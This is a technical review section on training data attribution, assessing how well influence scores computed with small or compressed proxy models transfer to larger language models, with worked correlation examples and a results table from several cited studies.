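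### Choosing training text for a larger model

In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used small language models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters to compute TRAK scores for a pool of 80 million text samples. For each set of scores, they trained the 760-million-parameter model on the samples rated most useful for SQuAD or LAMBADA. The selected samples gave much better results than random ones with all three sets of scores.

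The benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about four times less compute than the reference model, a far smaller gap than the factor of 175 for losses on whole sources. The scores estimated each sample's effect on average performance over thousands of test examples, so even this experiment doesn't show that a small model can trace a single answer to its training data.

### Do small and large models rank the same examples highest?

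The least favourable evidence comes from two of the largest language models used to compute influence scores. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computed EK-FAC scores for 5 million pretraining documents with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.02, even though both had trained on the same data.

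This result can coexist with the high correlations between whole sources. Suppose a document's influence is the sum of a source effect, which is the same in both models, and an individual effect, which is unrelated between the models and has seven times the standard deviation. Across single documents, the correlation between the two models is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 49} = 0.02$$

If a researcher averages 10,000 documents from each source, most of the individual effects cancel, and the correlation across sources becomes

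$$\frac{1}{1 + 49/10{,}000} \approx 0.995$$

A small model could therefore be an excellent guide to which website to include and useless for finding the document behind an answer.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the 0.02. Within each model, a document's influence on one mathematical question often predicted its influence on another question of the same type, so the scores contain a stable pattern. That pattern might reflect real differences in what the models learned, or errors in EK-FAC that are stable within a model but differ between models. The queries also differed, because each model wrote its own answers and the scores covered the full text, including the working. Separating these explanations would require retraining the models, which isn't practical at 7 or 35 billion parameters.

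Rankings from fine-tuned models overlap much more. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked about 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their EK-FAC influence on abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, two models from the same family, shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600. Unrelated rankings would share about 2.5%. The query was an average over 300 questions, which should reduce the noise from the wording of any single answer.

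Even so, the 1B model's list missed more than half of the 7B model's top examples. Agreement across model families was weaker. Of the 1,600 examples ranked highest using OLMo2-1B, 15.2% were among the 1,600 ranked lowest using Gemma3-4B, about six times as many as expected by chance. A developer who used the OLMo ranking to choose helpful examples for Gemma would therefore include some that are harmful according to Gemma's own scores.

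Retraining tests of transferred scores had similar results. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used one model's scores to filter another's training data, with models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters from several families. The models' scores broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but not on which were most influential. Filtering with transferred scores had some effect on misalignment after retraining, but generally less than filtering with the target model's own scores. Transfer did not improve steadily as the model supplying the scores got larger.

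*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that the sizes agreed more on average influence than on the most influential examples. In five of the six sizes, training examples contributed most on average during the middle of pretraining. The mix of subjects among the top 5% of examples varied more from size to size.

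### Does more abstract influence contradict this?

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential text shared phrases with the query in a small model but was related by theme in a large one. This finding and the consistency across sizes that Khaddaj and colleagues reported can both be true, because the first concerns individual passages and the second concerns whole sources of training data. An encyclopedia, for example, can improve both models even if the small one learns mostly from sentences with matching words and the large one from passages on a related subject. Swapping the whole encyclopedia in or out would then change both losses in the same direction.

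The model sizes in the two studies don't overlap either. Khaddaj and colleagues used a reference model with 760 million parameters, while the smallest of the four models in the other study had 810 million. The experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues therefore can't show whether influence stays consistent between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, the range in which the other study found the change in influential text.

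The findings would conflict if the correlations between losses were taken to show that a small model's top documents can replace a large model's. Ruis and colleagues' results on top documents are consistent with the shift towards abstraction, and they connect their low correlation to that shift. Their top 500 documents contained the answer to a factual question for 55% of queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Only 16 of each model's 40 factual questions were the same, so the different questions may explain part of the gap.

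The shift probably also depends on the query. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the influential sentences for reflexive pronouns included more related structures as they scaled up their experiments. They expect less change for quantifiers after "there", which a model can learn from a simple pattern. Word overlap also persists to some extent in models larger than GPT-2. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compared K-FAC with keyword search on six language models, including GPT-2 and OLMo2-1B, and found some agreement near the top of the rankings. A small proxy therefore works better for queries with a simple wording pattern than for an assistant's answer about being shut down.

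### Building a proxy from the large model

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, try to improve agreement by compressing the large model itself. Their method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a low-rank matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

$$\big\| C_\delta^{1/2} (W - \hat W)\, C_h^{1/2} \big\|_F$$

where $C_h$ and $C_\delta$ are built from the layer's inputs and output gradients, like the matrices $A$ and $S$ in EK-FAC. The formula penalizes errors most where inputs and gradients are large.

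Suppose a layer has two separate weights, 3 and 1, and the proxy can keep only one. Ordinary compression keeps the 3. If the root-mean-square inputs are 0.1 and 2 and the gradients are equally large, the weighted sizes are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 1 × 2 = 2, so IProX keeps the 1. A short second stage then trains the proxy to match the original model's gradients and output probabilities.

To test the proxies, Chen and colleagues used a version of TracIn to score the examples in Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the large model on the top-scoring 5%. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy (%) on three tests when the scores came from the large model itself, an existing smaller model, or an IProX proxy.

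| Large model | Own scores | Existing smaller model | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

IProX did better than the existing smaller model in every comparison, but several of its proxies were much larger than that model. Where the sizes were closest, the gain was 0.2 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen3. With K-FAC influence functions in place of TracIn, the smallest IProX proxies again did better than the existing models, by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma.

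Accuracy after selection doesn't measure how closely a proxy reproduces the large model's influence scores. In three of the four rows, data selected with the largest proxy's scores gave higher accuracy than data selected with the large model's own scores. A perfect copy of the large model's scores would have given the same accuracy, so the proxy must have ranked some examples differently. The table also has no column for a random 5% of the data, which would show how much any of the scores helped.

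Chen and colleagues directly measured rank agreement with the original scores only on a four-layer MLP with synthetic data. In that test, light compression by the ordinary method barely changed the loss, but the Spearman correlation between the influence scores fell much faster, so similar losses are not enough to infer similar influence. IProX preserved the ranking considerably better.

The time savings are also modest. On one GPU, scoring took about 90 minutes with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 43 to 51 minutes with an IProX proxy, including the time to build it. Chen and colleagues note that quality drops sharply once the rank falls below about 10% of the original, so the method can't produce a proxy 1,000 times smaller. IProX also requires the large model's weights. Anyone without them must use a separate small model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*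 reports that this works across model sizes if the architectures are similar but can fail badly if they aren't.

### What agreement across sizes lends to a method

If small and large models did depend on the same individual examples, a researcher could validate a method by retraining a small model and then use that model's scores for the large one. But a method's accuracy on the small model and the similarity between the two models don't determine its accuracy on the large one. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the small model's true effects, and those effects have a correlation of 0.95 with the large model's, the correlation between the scores and the large model's effects could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.67. Even a good result would support only the small model's scores, because the approximations might fail when scores are computed on the large model.

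The two models' scores can agree without either set being accurate. Luo and colleagues deleted the examples their rankings selected, or doubled their weight, and retrained. Although the 1B and 7B rankings overlapped, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples to encourage or discourage abstention had much larger effects than rewriting answers in random examples. This was generally true even when OLMo2-1B chose the examples for the other models.

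Scores from two models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found meaningful patterns even in scores from language models with random, untrained weights, so some of the agreement between trained models may come from features of the text that affect the gradients of almost any network. Scores from an untrained model of each size would provide a baseline for this. Training a second model of the same size with a different random seed would show how much disagreement comes from the seed alone. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with one seed and list this as a limitation.

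Retraining models of several sizes with the same groups of text removed would test both claims directly. Comparing the measured effects across sizes would test the claim about data, and comparing them with each model's own scores would test the claim about methods. Repeating the 270 training runs of Dai and colleagues on the same corpus, with 350 million parameters instead of 67 million, would take roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, which is expensive for a university but not for a company that trains large language models.
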